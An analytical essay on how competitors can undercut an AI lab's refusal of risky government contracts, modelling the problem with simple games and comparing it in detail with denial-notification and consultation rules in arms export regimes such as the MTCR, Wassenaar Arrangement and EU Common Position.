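# Preventing competitors from undercutting one AI lab's refusal of risky contracts

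## How a competitor can defeat a refusal

Companies that develop large AI models sell access to them to businesses, governments and armed forces, and occasionally turn down a contract because of what the buyer might do with the model. The refusal binds only the company that makes it. A buyer who can get a similar model elsewhere does so, and the refusal may change little except which company gets paid. Undercutting here means supplying a buyer with what another supplier has refused it because of the risk, even at a higher price.

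States that export arms and sensitive technology faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Some groups of these states adopted no-undercut rules, under which a member considering a sale first consults any other member that has refused essentially the same sale. Among AI developers, the problem became prominent in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models and the US Department of Defense replaced them with competitors' models.

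The second supplier may not know that anyone has refused, and the buyer has no reason to mention it. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of export controls by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that states report the sales they refuse partly so that others can avoid "inadvertently undercutting" them. The chair of one group of exporting states thought that even a month's delay in passing on such a report gave a buyer ample time to shop around.

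A second supplier may know of the refusal but judge the risk differently. It may trust the buyer more, have better safeguards, or know something the first supplier did not. It may also be right, in which case undercutting the refusal corrects a mistake. Hearing the first supplier's reasons could change the second supplier's mind or make it more confident.

A competitor may also know about the refusal, share the concern behind it, and still want the business. Its motives may go beyond profit. In the American debate over export controls, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) describes it, one camp argues that lost sales reduce market share and jobs, and that the damage to industry eventually weakens national security too. An AI developer could argue much the same about losing government work to a less careful rival. Telling such a competitor about the refusal and the reasons for it will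 not change its mind, because it already knows both.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a competitor took a contract for the revenue or because it honestly judged the risk differently. A company that wants the revenue will seldom say so, and both kinds of company would say they had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

### A state's denial and a company's refusal

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular foreign buyer, and a denial is a formal refusal of that permission. Controlled items include weapons and dual-use goods, which the Congressional Research Service (2018) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose AI model fits that definition. A use restriction is a term in an AI developer's contract or policy that bars certain uses of its model. Export denials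 and company refusals are comparable because each withholds a particular thing from a particular buyer for fear of what the buyer will do, and each leaves other suppliers free to sell to that buyer.

A state's denial of an export licence differs from a company's refusal in ways that matter for anyone hoping to copy the states' methods. A denial has the force of law and stops every exporter in the country, while a company's refusal stops only that company. The company also gives up its own revenue, whereas an official who denies a licence gives up someone else's. A denial normally leaves a record of the item, buyer and date, but a company's refusal may be no more than a negotiation that ended without a deal. A developer with use restrictions is also often willing to sell on certain terms. A rival can then undercut it by offering the same kind of model on looser terms, and the two companies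 may never agree on whether there was a refusal.

### Two labs and one contract

A small example shows when information can protect a refusal. Suppose two AI labs could each perform a contract worth 10. If only one accepts, it earns 10; if both accept, they split the work and earn 5 each. Each lab also subtracts a harm, h, from its earnings if anyone performs the contract, even if only the other lab does. The harm is the value the lab itself puts on whatever it fears from the contract, in the same units as the money. For now, assume that the two labs' models are perfect substitutes, so the harm is the same whether one lab does the work or both do.

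| The lab | Its rival | Payoff to the lab | If h = 6 | If h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses | refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accepts | refuses | 10 − h | 4 | −2 |
| accepts | accepts | 5 − h | −1 | −7 |
| refuses | accepts | −h | −6 | −12 |

If the rival accepts, the harm happens regardless, so a lab is 5 better off accepting than refusing, however large h is. If the rival refuses, accepting brings in 10 but causes harm that would otherwise not occur, so the lab gains by accepting only when h is below 10.

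With h = 6, then, accepting pays whatever the other lab does. Both accept and end up at −1, when both could have had 0 by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does best by defecting, though both would be better off if neither did. The trouble comes from what each lab leaves out. It weighs its own 6 of harm against a contract worth 10 and ignores the 6 that its rival suffers, so the two labs together bear 12 of harm to earn 10. (If h is below 5 there is no dilemma at all, since both labs would rather share the contract than leave it alone.)

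With h = 12, a lab that is sure its rival will refuse now prefers to refuse too, because it gets 0 instead of −2. A lab that expects its rival to accept still accepts, because it gets −7 instead of −12. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each settle for a hare alone. Mutual refusal and mutual acceptance are both stable once they exist.

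Whether a lab does better by refusing depends on p, the probability that its rival refuses. Accepting is worth 5 + 5p − h on average, and refusing is worth −(1 − p)h, so refusing is better when p is greater than 5/(h − 5). For h = 12, that is 5/7, or about 71%. A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats the chances as even, refuses only if h is above 15. Two labs can therefore each believe that a contract does more harm than it is worth, and both still perform it because neither is confident enough that the other will refuse.

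Whether a refusal holds depends on whether h is above or below 10, the full value of the contract. If h is above 10, a lab that learns of its rival's refusal has good reason to match it, and the rival has no reason to go back on it, so sharing this information can help sustain the refusal. If h is below 10, a lab that learns of its rival's refusal knows it can take the whole 10 for itself. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A risky contract can be either one, depending on how much harm the suppliers think it will do.

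That dependence leaves some room for persuasion. A lab that put the harm at 6 may put it at 12 after hearing why its rival refused, which changes the game it is playing. The reasons for a refusal affect h, whereas notice of the refusal affects p. But if h stays under 10 after the lab has heard all the reasons, the payoffs themselves have to change.

A large enough penalty on any lab that accepts would make it unprofitable to undercut a refusal, whether the penalty comes from a law, departing staff or other customers. With h = 6, a penalty between 4 and 5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty above 5 makes refusing the better choice whatever the rival does. Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the labs face a long run of such contracts, and each refuses until the other accepts one, then accepts every later contract. The first lab to accept gets 4 now and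 −1 on each later contract, whereas each lab gets 0 throughout if both keep refusing. Refusing is at least as good as accepting if each lab gives the next contract at least 80% of the weight it gives the present one. Each lab must also be able to see what the other has accepted, but that information matters here only because a lab caught accepting loses on future contracts.

### More than two suppliers

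Each additional supplier gives the buyer another chance to find one that will accept the contract. If each supplier independently refuses with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them refuse is 64% with two suppliers, 33% with five, and 11% with ten. For five suppliers to have a 50% chance of all refusing, each would have to refuse about 87% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because suppliers who read the same news about a buyer will tend to refuse together. If their judgements matched perfectly, the chance of a joint refusal would go back up to 80%. But a single supplier that thinks the harm is trivial is enough to defeat the refusal, however strongly the other four feel.

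A competitor can defeat a refusal without having bad motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of agents who care only about the common good and can each take some step on their own. They showed that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best for everyone. This happens because the agent most optimistic about the step decides whether it is taken, and that agent is likely to be too optimistic.

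*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies to this argument by drawing on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 work on voting. Rational agents would not act on their private impressions alone. If someone else is going to take the step anyway, an agent's choice makes no difference to the outcome. The choice matters only if all the others have held back, which is itself evidence that the step is a bad idea. A rational supplier should therefore be more cautious than its own assessment suggests. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to agents who care only about the outcome, and a company that earns 10 by accepting also cares about the money. It is also a lot to expect a sales team to work through. Telling the fifth supplier that four others have refused would give it the same evidence more simply.

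### What an undercut refusal can still change

In the two-lab game, a lab that expects its rival to accept always does better by accepting too. Politicians have long defended arms sales this way. In 2014, after the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, British foreign secretary Philip Hammond called the gas's origin a rather immaterial point, since the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that a sale is permissible if the victims would have been no better off without it.

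The argument depends not only on whether another seller is willing but also, as Christensen points out, on how much other sellers can deliver, when, and at what price. If Britain and the United States both offer weapons to Bahrain and Britain's are cheaper, buying from Britain leaves the Bahraini government with money it could spend on more weapons. Buyers also do not usually pick suppliers at random, so a buyer refused by its first choice will probably get something that arrives later, costs more or is worse.

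The worked example assumes perfect substitutes. Suppose instead that a refusal removes some share of the harm even when the rival accepts, because the work starts later or the rival's model does it less well. Refusing is then better than accepting, even without cooperation, if the harm avoided is greater than the 5 forgone. For h = 12, the refusal has to remove about 42% of the harm, and for h = 6, about 83%. Those are large shares, and whether a refusal can reach them depends on how hard the product is to replace.

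In the arms trade, how much a refusal hurts the buyer varies widely. According to GAO, a US official credited joint controls by dozens of states with delaying weapons programmes, driving buyers into elaborate procurement networks and leaving them with older, less effective technology, though the auditors warned that other policies might deserve part of the credit. Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) looks at the harder case of one supplier, the United States, cutting off a customer by itself. Small arms are easy to replace because factories all over the world make comparable ones. Advanced fighter aircraft are harder to replace, and a new type requires new spare parts, training and maintenance. When the United States suspended arms to Pakistan during the Cold War, China filled the gap, mostly with small arms and less advanced equipment. By the time of the study,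 China was offering far more modern systems, so a buyer refused by the United States had less to lose.

A refusal can also lead the buyer to make the product itself. The American embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978 caused a severe shortage and pushed the country to build its own arms industry. Over the following decades, the imported share of its defence equipment fell from 70% to 30%, and Turkey became a significant exporter.

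The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic gives some idea of where AI models fall on this scale. In March 2026, staff and contractors interviewed for Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) expected the switch to be slow and expensive. Several thought Claude, Anthropic's model, was better than the alternatives, and some tasks were being done by hand in Excel again. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The switch went faster than that. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the department's head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, said that the move was about 90% complete and that users of one major system liked the newer version of ChatGPT "a lot better". Both Michael and the staff who had built their work around Claude had reason to favor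 their own side. By early October the department had stopped using Claude and moved to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about seven months after the order to remove it and, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), more than a month past the Pentagon's own deadline.

Seven months is a real delay, but the department kept using Claude during the changeover, so the switch strained budgets and staff time more than it limited what the military could do. Much of that burden arose because Claude was already built into military software. A developer that refuses before anyone depends on its model would impose less of it. On this evidence, frontier models are closer to small arms than to fighter jets, because a large buyer can replace one supplier with another within a year,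 at some expense.

Some people would refuse a contract even if their refusal changed nothing. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some AI experts have committed never to work for the Department of Defense. Such a commitment does not depend on what anyone else decides. Christensen explains the philosophical case with a story from Bernard Williams, in which a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers offers to free nineteen if a traveller, Jim, kills the other one. Many philosophers who reject judging acts purely by their results still think Jim may accept, partly because that villager would die anyway. Victor Tadros changed the story so that the soldier means to kill only one person and will give Jim some jellybeans for doing it instead. The victim is no worse off, yet it seems plainly wrong for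 Jim to do it.

The comparison with a seller is imperfect because Jim has to intend the death to get the jellybeans, whereas an arms exporter may only foresee what the buyer will do, and would be just as content if the weapons were never fired. Christensen suggests that the sale can still be wrong as exploitation, because the seller treats other people's exposure to danger as a chance to profit. To those who care only about consequences, he replies that victims can reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller places little value on their lives, and that this insult adds to whatever harm the weapons do, even if a different seller would have stepped in.

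In the two-lab game, a lab that thinks this way assigns a penalty to its own acceptance, separate from h and independent of what its rival does. If h is 6 or 12 and the penalty is above 5, the lab refuses even when it is certain to be undercut.

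## What the arms export rules require

States that export weapons and sensitive technology report their refusals to one another under five main sets of rules. Four belong to export control regimes, which are informal groups of supplier states that agree on common lists and guidelines. The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, has 35 members and covers missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction, along with the parts and technology to build them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers goods useful for making chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods. The fifth set, the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), governs military exports by EU members.

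Under all of these rules, a state that denies an export licence reports the denial to the other members in a denial notification. When one of them later receives an application, it checks whether another member has already refused essentially the same sale. If so, members of the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the EU must consult the denying state before approving the sale. Wassenaar members may approve it first and report the approval afterwards. In every case, the second state makes its own decision and can approve the sale.

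Only the EU's rules have the force of law. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) calls its guidelines non-binding, although its members commit to applying them through national law. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contain a similar provision.

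In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Arms Export Control* (2025), EU ministers described the Common Position as legally binding. Many practical details, including how long a consultation may take, appear only in the Council's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), a handbook for licensing officials that does not replace the Common Position.

When GAO examined the four regimes in 2002, Wassenaar was the only one with deadlines for reporting a denial.

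| Rules | What members report | Deadline for reporting | How long a denial counts | Consultation before approval? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Denials of items on its control list | None in 2002 | No period given in its public summary | Yes | Political commitment |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Denials of nuclear-related dual-use items | None in 2002 | While the notification is "active" | Yes | Political commitment |
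| Australia Group | Denials of listed chemical and biological items | None in 2002 | Until it expires or the denying state withdraws it | Yes | Political commitment |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Denials of dual-use goods, but not of arms | 60 days for sensitive items; twice a year for the rest | Three years | No. Notice follows within 60 days of approval, for sensitive items only | Political commitment |
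| EU Common Position | Denials of military goods, and of dual-use goods meant for armed or security forces | "Without undue delay" | Three years | Yes, with three weeks to reply | Legally binding |

### What counts as a denial

The EU has the most detailed definition of a denial. Under the Common Position, a denial is a state's refusal to authorise a sale that would otherwise have gone ahead, or to let the exporter conclude the contract. Depending on national procedure, it can also include refusing permission to start negotiations or giving a negative answer to a formal enquiry about a specific order.

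Under the Council of the European Union's handbook, an authority must notify the other members if it turns down an exporter's written request that gives the destination country, the goods and their quantity, the recipient and the proposed end-user (whoever will finally use the goods). It must also notify them if it revokes an existing licence, or if it has already reported a relevant denial to another regime.

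Refusals at an early stage matter because governments often discourage a sale before anyone applies for a licence. These informal denials leave no formal refusal to report. GAO learned that Australia, France and Japan all steered exporters away from applications that would probably fail, so other governments got no warning that a worrying buyer was looking for the goods. The EU definition would cover a refusal given to an exporter who wrote in with the details of an order, but not a hint given over the phone.

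Governments also have to decide when a denial is final enough to report. In 2002 the United States waited until the exporter had appealed or given up its right to appeal. The State Department proposed first sending other members a provisional notice, called a "denial on inquiry". If they get no such notice, a buyer can approach other suppliers while the first exporter is still appealing.

Some no-undercut rules do not cover denials made under catch-all controls, which let a government stop an item that is on no control list because it may be going to a weapons programme. The Australia Group encourages its members to share information about these denials but does not require them to consult before undercutting one. The MTCR makes the same exception, according to *Missile Technology FAQs* from BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that licenses dual-use exports, though many countries take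 their partners' catch-all denials into account anyway. These rules therefore miss cases in which a government had particular reason to worry about the buyer, since the item alone would not have required a licence.

### Reporting the denial

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires members to report denied exports only for dual-use goods. For weapons, members report deliveries to non-members every six months, in eight categories ranging from battle tanks to small arms. A member that refuses to sell tanks doesn't have to report the refusal, though it may. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* also says that members report only transfers for arms, but both transfers and denials for dual-use goods.

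Wassenaar members report denied dual-use exports in more detail when the goods are more sensitive. For items on the Sensitive List and Very Sensitive List, members report each denial individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The suggested contents include the names and addresses of the end-user and any intermediaries, the quantity, the stated use and the reason for the denial. For everything else on the dual-use list, members report totals of denials twice a year. These reports give the destination country, the type of item, the number of licences and units, and a reason, but the suggested contents do not include the buyer's name.

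For less sensitive dual-use items, Wassenaar members exchanged only half-yearly totals of denials for each country. These totals would seldom have helped a licensing official reviewing one company's application to avoid undercutting another member's denial. In 2002, according to GAO, more than three-quarters of Wassenaar's dual-use items were in this group.

EU members enter each denial in an online system named after COARM, the Council working party on conventional arms exports. A notification must give the destination, the consignee (the party that receives the shipment), the end-user, a description of the goods (detailed if possible) and their stated use. It must also give the Common Position criterion behind the denial and the facts that led the state to apply it. Other members can therefore learn much about why the state refused before asking it any questions.

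In 2002, how quickly the other regimes circulated denial notifications depended largely on whether they used paper. The Australia Group sent out physical documents weekly and the MTCR did so monthly, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group took about two days by email. These times don't include any delay before a member submitted its notification.

A denial notification can also serve as a sales lead, because it can identify a customer who has money to spend and has just lost a supplier. In the two-lab game, a supplier that cares little about the harm would want that information. The Common Position therefore requires states to keep denials and consultations confidential and forbids them to use the information for commercial advantage. Wassenaar members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. Sending the notifications to governments also reduces the risk, since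 governments do not earn the revenue from the sale themselves, though they may care a great deal about their exporters.

### Matching a new application to an old denial

An essentially identical transaction is a proposed sale close enough to a denied one to trigger the no-undercut rule. If the definition is too narrow, a buyer can avoid the rule by changing a detail of the order, but if it is too broad, officials will spend their time consulting about sales that have little to do with the original concern.

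The Australia Group has a fairly exact definition. Chemicals and biological agents must be the same substance, and equipment must have the same or similar specifications and performance. In either case, the consignee must be the same. Read literally, the consignee condition would let a buyer avoid the rule by having the goods shipped to a new trading company. BIS describes the test in the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group a little differently, as the same or similar items going to the same end-user. That version would be harder to avoid in this way.

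The Council of the European Union's handbook lists points for assessing whether two transactions are essentially identical, including technical specifications, quantities and volumes, customers and end-users. It gives no formula for combining them and no threshold for any of them. The state with the new application decides, and could find that an order for 150 units matches a denied order for 200 but that an order for two does not. Because the list covers both customers and end-users, a new intermediary does not by itself make the transaction different.

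Neither the Australia Group's definition nor the EU's list mentions the buyer's intended use of the goods. Officials may still consider it under the EU rules, because the list is open-ended and EU notifications record the stated use. But the rules mainly go by the goods and the buyer. That works better for physical items than it would for AI contracts, because the same customer may want the same model for both harmless and dangerous work.

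Wassenaar's founding document uses the phrase "essentially identical transaction" without defining it.

A denial also has to be recent to count. The EU and Wassenaar both look back three years. Australia Group members must consult unless the denial has expired or the denying state has withdrawn it, but the guidelines do not give a number of years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "active" denial notifications, which implies that they eventually lapse. Expiry prevents an old denial from counting against a buyer indefinitely, but it also benefits buyers who are willing to wait.

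Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are supposed to be especially restrained about supplying sensitive nuclear facilities and technology to a state if more than one government has active notifications about organisations on that state's territory. Two governments' concerns about dual-use purchases can therefore count against a much larger sale.

### Consultation, decision and explanation

In a consultation, the state considering a sale asks the denying state for its reasons before deciding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring this for dual-use goods in 1992, after Iraq's secret weapons programme had shown how much a determined buyer could obtain under the existing controls. MTCR members must consult before they even consider exporting a listed item that another member has reported as denied. The MTCR does not distinguish between sales to members and non-members, whereas Wassenaar's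 notifications concern only sales to non-members.

In the EU, the state considering the sale enters its request for consultation in the COARM system. The denying state has three weeks to answer or to say that it needs longer. If it does neither, the other state can assume there is no objection. A slow ministry therefore cannot block a sale by failing to reply, and a state that wants its denial respected has to be ready to defend it.

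The state considering the sale then decides for itself, and has a month after its decision to inform the other members. If it approves the sale, the Council of the European Union's Common Position also requires it to explain its decision to the denying state in detail. If it refuses, it must issue its own denial notification, so any other supplier the buyer approaches will find two denials instead of one.

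Apart from the consultation rule, the Common Position limits an EU member's discretion through eight criteria for judging exports. Under several of them a state must refuse, for example when there is a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods for internal repression. States may consider their commercial and industrial interests, but these must not affect how they apply the criteria. Two members who agree that such a risk is clear must therefore both refuse, however much the contract is worth. Members can still disagree about whether the risk is clear, and a consultation gives the denying state a chance to change the other's mind.

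The public texts of the MTCR and the Australia Group set no time limit for answering a consultation and do not require members to explain an approval. GAO found that in 2002 these two groups and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not collect information on the licences their members approved, so a state that had denied a sale might never learn that another member had allowed it, unless that member consulted it.

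The EU does not require consultation over every denial. Some members have national policies stricter than the Common Position. If a state refuses a licence solely because of such a policy, it still notifies the others and gives the reason, but another member may approve the same sale without consulting it or explaining the decision in detail. The exception is reasonable, since the other members never agreed to the stricter standard. But it also means the rule helps the most cautious state least when that state acts on its own standards. An AI developer with stricter limits than its competitors would be in much the same position.

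### Wassenaar's notice after the sale

The Wassenaar Arrangement expressly leaves members free to approve transfers similar to one another member has denied, and they don't have to consult that member first. If the item is on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List and the denial took place in the previous three years, the approving member must notify all other members of the approval, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The text does not require it to give reasons. A member can still ask the denying state about the case through ordinary diplomatic channels.

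A state that consults before approving an export may hear something that raises its estimate of the harm, and it learns whether the denying state still stands by its refusal. Either can change its decision. A notice that arrives 60 days after the approval comes too late to affect that decision, and the goods may already have left the country.

Such a notice can still be of some use if the same suppliers expect to deal with each other for years, because a state that learns it was undercut can respond on later sales, as in the repeated two-lab game. Wassenaar's notice provides that information for sensitive goods. Wassenaar's routine reports of approved sales are much less useful, because they come twice a year and name the destination country but not the buyer.

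### What changed in April 2025

The EU revised the Common Position in April 2025 but did not change the no-undercut rule in Article 4, which contains the duties to report denials, consult and explain. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) replaced the articles on the criteria for refusal, end-use checks, dual-use goods, cooperation between members and the date of the next review.

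The changes to the criteria may still affect consultations. The 2008 text required states to refuse military goods if there was a clear risk that the recipient might use them for internal repression. The new text extends this to goods that might be used to "commit or facilitate" repression, serious gender-based violence or other serious violations of human rights. States must also now consider whether a buyer might use the goods to get around UN or EU sanctions. A denying state therefore has somewhat broader grounds to argue that its partners must refuse too.

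Another change encourages members to exchange more information, including about denials, and to consult each other on their assessments of risk. The handbook, which the Council updated the same day, describes how members can use the COARM system to share what they know about problematic buyers, or to urgently request information about licences that others have already granted to a country in crisis. This partly covers a gap in the no-undercut rule, which does not apply if the more permissive state approves its sale before anyone else has refused. The handbook also encourages, but does not require, states to reassess existing licences when important new information appears.

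The same revision lets members that develop military equipment together agree on simplified procedures for selling it abroad. The next review of the Common Position is due by 15 April 2030.

### COCOM's veto

During the Cold War, Western states and their allies had a much stronger rule. They restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which had 17 members by the end. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the committee for an exception, and a single objection was enough to block the sale.

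COCOM was not a treaty organisation either, so its veto depended on political agreement rather than law. The online encyclopedia entry *Wassenaar Arrangement* on doc.surf calls COCOM's successor "considerably less strict" and adds that individual members have no veto over the organisation's decisions. That is true of sales, since members can no longer block each other's exports as they could under COCOM. But Wassenaar still makes its collective decisions by consensus, so any member can block a new entry on the control lists or the admission of a new state.

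A veto prevents undercutting because one state's refusal binds all the others, so it doesn't have to guess what they will do and no competitor can take the contract. But a veto also gives the decision to whichever member is most worried about a sale. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because it blocks too many harmless sales instead of approving too many risky ones. Consultation avoids both errors only if the states involved are willing to learn from one another.

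COCOM's members also had a common adversary. In November 1993 they agreed that COCOM's East-West focus no longer made sense, and it ended at the end of March 1994. Two years later, Russia was among the 33 founding members of Wassenaar. States that had let allies veto their sales to the Soviet bloc had much less reason to let Russia veto their sales to any country in the world.

### One sale under each set of rules

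Suppose that on 1 June 2025 state A refuses to license 200 pairs of night-vision goggles for the national police of a country outside all these groups, because it fears the police will use them to hunt down protesters. On 1 August 2026, 14 months later, an exporter in state B applies to sell the same police force 150 pairs of a comparable model.

If A and B are both EU members, B has to consult A, because the denial is less than three years old, the goods and the end-user match, and the smaller quantity would be a weak reason to call this a different transaction. It makes little difference whether the goggles are military or dual-use, because the Common Position also applies the consultation rule to listed dual-use goods that appear to be for a country's armed forces or internal security forces. If B enters its request on 10 August, A has until 31 August to answer or ask for more time.

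Suppose A replies with evidence that the police have already used similar goggles in night raids on opposition activists. B must then decide whether there is a clear risk under the criteria. The 2025 wording makes that easier to establish, since goggles could facilitate repression without injuring anyone. If B approves the sale on 14 September, it must give A a detailed explanation and inform the other members by 14 October. If B refuses, it issues its own denial notification. If A had refused only because of a national ban stricter than the Common Position, B could have approved the sale without consulting A.

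If A and B belong to Wassenaar but not to the EU, the result depends on how their governments classify the goggles:

- As military equipment, they fall outside denial reporting, so B may never hear of A's refusal. B would not have to report the delivery either, since goggles do not belong to any of the eight categories of arms.
- As ordinary dual-use goods, they would appear in A's half-yearly totals, where B would see that A had denied licences for the police force's country but probably not who the buyer was. B could approve the sale without notifying anyone.
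- As goods on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List, they would require A to send an individual report by 31 July 2025, naming the police force. B could still approve the sale on 14 September 2026 without consulting A, but would have to notify all members by 13 November at the latest.

Even in the most sensitive category, A's duty to report is debatable. Wassenaar members report denials made for reasons relevant to the group's purposes, which concern international and regional security and terrorism. A government could conclude that it need not report a denial meant to protect citizens from their own police.

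The MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group would not be involved, because ordinary night-vision goggles are not on their lists. Their rules would apply if the item were, for instance, a large fermenter, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. If A had denied one to a laboratory, B would have to consult A before approving a similar fermenter for the same laboratory. B would first need to check that A's denial was still in force, because the Australia Group's guidelines do not make clear whether a denial lasts 14 months.

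COCOM would have covered the sale only if the goggles were on its embargo list and the police force belonged to one of the communist countries it targeted. B would then have had to bring the sale to the committee, where A could have blocked it by objecting. A would have had no veto over a sale to a police force anywhere else.

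## How well the arms export rules have worked

Nobody outside the governments involved knows how often a no-undercut rule has stopped a sale. The public evidence consists mainly of an American audit from 2002, yearly counts from the EU, and a few sales that made the news because other members objected to them. Many states had never reported a denial by 2002, and in the best-known disputes the seller went ahead anyway. But EU members consult one another about a few dozen sales a year, and a government can drop a sale after a consultation without any public record.

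### What the auditors found in 2002

GAO examined the denial notifications that members had sent to the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and interviewed officials from eight foreign governments. It depended on the State Department for the regimes' documents, and many arrived months late. The department took six months to produce notifications from the MTCR and the Australia Group because staff had to search drawers of paper files, but it retrieved those from the other two regimes' electronic systems in minutes. An American licensing official checking a new application against old MTCR or Australia Group denials would presumably have had to search the same paper files.

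The auditors counted 951 notifications across the four regimes, 66% of them from three countries. Depending on the regime, 45% to 65% of members had never reported a denial.

These figures do not prove that anyone broke the rules. Some officials guessed that reports were missing because small exporters may receive few applications for sensitive goods and have no reason to refuse any of them. An analysis of one regime recommended in 2000 that the regime find out why its members reported so little, but GAO saw no evidence that it had tried. GAO could not find out either, because it had no access to other countries' licensing records.

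American records showed that, since 1996, the United States had not told the Australia Group about 27 export licences it had denied. The buyers were in countries including China, India and Syria, and 15 of the denials involved chemicals that can be ingredients of toxic agents. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report the denials, because the government had refused the licences for reasons other than preventing the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Officials at the Australia Group's secretariat thought members should report every denial of a listed item, whatever the reason.

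The department's own files also weaken its argument. They showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the 27 cases for exactly those weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported them. Another five cases involved buyers it had named in earlier notifications, so other members had at least some warning about those. The United States was one of the most active reporters in the other regimes, so if it had gaps like this, less active members probably had them too.

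Lateness was even harder to measure. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group recorded the date they denied a sale, while others recorded the date they told the group. For the MTCR, the State Department's records gave only the month. Wassenaar members met their deadlines about 36% of the time between 1997 and 2001. The Wassenaar secretariat objected that it was still entering notifications into a new database, and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage. The figure also predates general use of the electronic system, so it is a poor guide to how punctual members are now.

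More recent evidence from related agreements suggests that governments still find reporting burdensome, even when the law requires it. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, obliges its parties to report their arms transfers every year. According to the Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports, the rate of annual reporting had fallen to 57% in 2023, and a fifth of the parties had never reported. The EU's Common Position also requires member states to submit export data, but *Strengthening EU arms export controls through increased information exchange* (Cops, 2018) notes that the EU's reports for 2014, 2015 and 2016 contained nothing from Greece.

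### Why nobody could check for undercutting

Showing that one state has undercut another requires matching a denial with a later approval. The three regimes with no-undercut rules did not collect records of approvals, and Wassenaar's half-yearly totals were too coarse to match with particular denials. GAO could therefore say only that compliance was "difficult to assess". This was its most important finding about the rules, because it meant that no reliable estimate of compliance existed.

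A database that records only denials is best at revealing failed attempts to buy. American officials showed the auditors how they could search the Nuclear Suppliers Group's database for buyers that were shopping around several members. Such a search can find a buyer that two states refused, because it appears twice. But a buyer that one state refused and another supplied appears only once, just like a buyer that gave up after the first refusal.

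One State Department official told the auditors that the regimes did not need to share approvals, because members were "self-policing" and the rule rested on trust. A state that relies on trust alone has no way to discover that a partner has skipped a consultation, though trust may be enough between governments that want the same thing. In May 2002 the United States itself proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group start reporting approvals. Other members worried about disclosing their companies' commercial information, and the department could not say whether the group would ever adopt the proposal.

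By October the department seemed less supportive of telling other members about American approvals. In its written reply to GAO, it said it did not "necessarily see the nonproliferation utility" of doing so. Five days before the letter's date, one of its deputy assistant secretaries had called for members to share more approvals so that they could monitor undercutting.

The department mainly argued that the audit had revealed no weaknesses that mattered for the spread of weapons. It said regime members other than Russia contributed little to the weapons programmes of concern, which got most of their listed goods from countries outside the regimes. It also considered licensing decisions less useful to share than intelligence about front companies and buying patterns. GAO replied that the department had listed members' commitments without showing that members kept them.

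If the department was right about where the goods came from, members seldom undercut each other on the most dangerous items. But this would not show that the no-undercut rule was responsible, because members may simply have agreed about which buyers to refuse.

### Gaps between the control lists

One country's denial of a licence does not stop a sale from another country where the exporter does not need one. Members of a regime agree on changes to the common control list, but each then has to write them into its own law, and some took a year or longer. After Wassenaar members agreed on changes in December 2000, the EU adopted them within three months, but the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. In the meantime, a buyer could in principle get a newly listed item from the slower country without any official reviewing the sale.

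The State Department knew of no case in which a weapons programme had benefited from such a delay. GAO was not very reassured, because none of the regimes tracked when members put the changes into effect.

Members can also weaken a shared control openly. In 2002 Wassenaar's threshold for controlling high-performance computers was 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. The United States formally kept that threshold but exempted much faster machines from licensing. That January it announced that it would extend the exemption to computers of up to 190,000 million operations per second, even for buyers in China, India and Russia. Several other members accused it of acting alone. Eight months later, Wassenaar members agreed to raise the common threshold to the same level.

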